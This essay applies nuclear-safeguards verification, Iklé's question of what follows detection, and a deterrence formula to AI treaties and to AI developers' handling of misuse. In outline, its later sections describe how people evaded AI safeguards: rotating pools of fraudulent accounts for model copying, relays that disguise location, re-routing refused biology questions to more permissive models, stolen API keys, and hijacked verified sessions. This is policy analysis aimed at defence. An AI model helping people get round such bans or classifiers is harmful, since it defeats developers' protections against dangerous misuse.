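The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Its inspectors can't physically stop a state from taking its own uranium, so they rely on evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) treats the nuclear treaties as a case study for agreements on AI.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspections deter states "through the risk of early detection". The glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", but it is expected to rise as detection improves. Two measures help inspectors decide what counts as early. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

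| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA rules under which inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, the time a state needs to turn the material into weapon components. Plutonium metal takes much less time to convert than low-enriched uranium, so it needs far more frequent checks. Estimates of conversion time err on the short side because they assume that the state has already built its factories and tested the other parts of the weapon. But if inspectors take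 the whole conversion time to detect a diversion, governments can respond only while the state moves the material and assembles the weapon, two steps the estimates leave out.

Inspectors also have to plan for concealment. A state might borrow material from another site for an inspection, or replace missing fuel with dummies. A data centre's owner could borrow chips in the same way, so inspectors would do better to visit several sites at once.

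An AI treaty could define a significant quantity of computing power and estimate how long a state would need to train a dangerous model with it. Finished weights would be like plutonium metal, since their owner can use them almost immediately, while idle chips would be more like low-enriched uranium. But negotiators would have to keep revising the significant quantity because, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, which depends on physics, the computing power required for a given ability keeps falling as training methods improve.

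### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material Iraq declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in facilities it hadn't declared. Inspectors discovered the extent of this programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, so detection alone took years. In 1993 the IAEA began looking for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which led to a new model agreement in 1997. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in the safeguards system to the years after 1991. If inspectors under an AI treaty checked only declared chips, they could likewise miss violations that used undeclared ones.

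In North Korea, inspectors noticed the problem quickly. The country joined the treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992 (IAEA, 1993). The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium. Inspections and analysis suggested that it was hiding more, according to RFE/RL. The inspectors asked to visit two sites that might contain nuclear waste, but North Korea refused, saying the sites were military.

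In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach on 1 April, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. An account hosted by the United Nations records that the Security Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply. The resolution came a year after the declaration, while the longest conversion time for plutonium is three months.

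Detection and pressure delayed North Korea's nuclear programme by several years but didn't stop it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, and a deal with the United States the next year froze its plutonium production until 2002. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important role in North Korea's decisions. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), a think-tank study of four cases of cheating, lists North Korean violations of four agreements, a joint statement and several Security Council resolutions.

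### What a violator expects after detection

The question in Roberts' title comes from a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article by the strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) had already argued that the risk of detection won't deter violators unless they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. The 1961 article adds that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

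Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. Punitive measures, such as a large military build-up, leave the violator worse off than before. Iklé expected restorative measures to deter poorly, because a violator would gain if it went undetected and break even if it were caught.

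The Becker condition shows why. Let e be the chance of detection and r the chance that a detected violation brings a timely response. If that response takes away the gain G and imposes a penalty P, cheating doesn't pay when

e · r > G/(G + P).

A purely restorative response has no penalty, so the right-hand side is 1 and cheating pays unless both detection and response are certain. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 5, e · r has to exceed 0.67. Inspectors who catch 90% of violations deter only violators who put the chance of a response above 74%. If violators put it at 30%, even perfect inspections won't deter them.

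Iklé had several reasons to think r would be low. People around the world soon forget a violation, and an injured government may not want to endanger policies it cares about more. Punishing the violator also requires what he called a "double sacrifice", since the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

Roberts adds that countries have little reason to help when a violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states, for instance, took little interest in North Korea. Governments may also doubt the evidence, or find it more convenient to argue about it than to act on it. In Roberts' account, the United States lost credibility in the 1980s when it failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons.

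Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime. Iraq now looks like a partial exception, because American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. War, inspections and sanctions had achieved more than many governments believed. This suggests that a system built on evidence also has to provide convincing evidence when a violation has stopped.

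### AI agreements and company promises

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break AI treaties unless others threaten force, and their answer to Iklé is sabotage. A rival would begin with espionage, then secretly spoil the training run, and then attack the data centre or its power supply, first with software and finally with weapons. This could greatly shorten t_act, because the rival wouldn't have to wait for the Security Council or prove its case to anyone.

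The same speed makes mistakes more likely, and a state that misreads its intelligence might attack an ordinary data centre. The target could also discourage sabotage by threatening to retaliate, which is the first of Iklé's three escape routes. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

A less ambitious agreement would need less enforcement. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China accept limited monitoring in return for warning of each other's progress, with no cap on what either builds. A country that got such a warning could speed up its own work or strengthen its defences without persuading others to punish anyone. But each extra assurance could reveal valuable secrets, according to the article.

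Iklé's question also applies to promises by AI companies. A company that breaks the voluntary White House accord mainly has to worry about the reaction of officials, customers and investors. It may be able to withstand a week of bad publicity, especially if its model is better than its rivals'. The promise would be more credible if the consequence were set in advance, for example in a contract that let a cloud provider cut off the company's access to chips if an audit found a violation.

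Publicity has a poor record of stopping companies from copying others' models. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly named three companies for copying its models. It later found further campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers, including MiniMax, one of the three. The largest, by people affiliated with Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba absorbed the reaction, in Iklé's terms, by quickly moving its traffic to a second pool. The bans may have made the copying slower or more expensive, but neither they nor the publicity ended it.

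### What AI companies do when they find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists five steps: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve safeguards. After a series of data thefts by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, Anthropic also contacted the authorities, other companies and the victims. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI bans the accounts and, where appropriate, shares information with partners.

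A developer's first clue to misuse may come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can see a scammer approach a stranger even when the chatbot's developer may see only a request for a friendly message.

Developers most routinely report misuse to outside organizations when it involves child abuse material. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find on their services. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* states that the company reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025 to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. For most other misuse, the developer has to decide whom to tell and how much to tell them.

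Some violations went on for weeks before anyone stopped them. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model, to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. One of the ShinyHunters intruders used a stolen key for about three weeks. Stolen keys lengthen the second delay because their use is logged under the rightful owner's name. Some thefts were over long before a ban could help. In one break-in, the intruders went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. The company caught and chose to publish all these cases, so they can't show how long a typical violation lasts or how many go unnoticed.

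Bans often fail to keep people out. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for mutations that make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and other AI developers.

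The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was using the platform again through accounts under new identities and had started sending more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't assert that the researchers meant any harm, but the case shows that a ban is only a small setback for a well-organised violator. The same OpenAI report describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia.

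The filter did better than the ban because it blocked all the exchanges connected with the original request, whoever held the account. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, which mostly gave clerical help. This limited what the researcher could get during the weeks it took to detect the work.

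### Making a ban last

Banning an account doesn't stop its user from opening another. Identity checks are meant to prevent this. If the developer has already tied an account to a passport, it knows at once whom to investigate, and a banned user needs another identity to return, not just another email address. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of trouble, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who don't provide it. Most users therefore avoid the check, but it can help only after the developer has noticed something suspicious.

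Tiered access, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted-access schemes, requires users to be checked before they can use the most dangerous abilities. After reviewing its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because a classifier can't reliably detect how a scientist intends to use an answer. Approved users usually also have a job and a reputation to lose, so they come closer to meeting Shavell's conditions for relying on penalties after the harm.

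The person who passes the check may not be the one using the account. One account in Anthropic's report relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Another group sent victims to an imitation verification page that forwarded their details to a real service, then took over the verified session. A passkey tied to a physical device makes a stolen password useless, but an attacker may still be able to use a stolen session. The developer still has to watch for accounts whose activity looks like that of many different people.

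Attribution can also conflict with speed. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a network of fake accounts before it acts, instead of banning each account as it appears. The copying continues during the investigation, but identifying the organisation makes it harder for it to return. A dating scam that reaches 1,800 new people a day calls for an immediate ban, even if the investigation then takes longer.

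### Weights that nobody can recall

When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can change the filter on its servers and protect every later conversation, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one, but existing copies will keep working. Even if a takedown eliminated 99% of 10,000 downloaded copies, 100 would remain, and any one of their owners could upload the model again.

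The developer has no other response because there is no account to close and no log to read. The same is true when weights leak, except that the developer may be able to sue the thief.

Banning an account can do little to stop a system that runs elsewhere. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design. But the platform ran on local computers with local AI models, so the ban did not affect its operation.

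A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but other people can still respond to the harm. The police can arrest violators they identify by other means, software companies can fix flaws that the model might exploit, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. These measures take time and have to assume that violators will keep the model. As a precaution, the developer can offer the model only on its own servers for a few months and study how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. This gives the developer some evidence while it can still withhold them, although violators who expect the weights to be published may wait.
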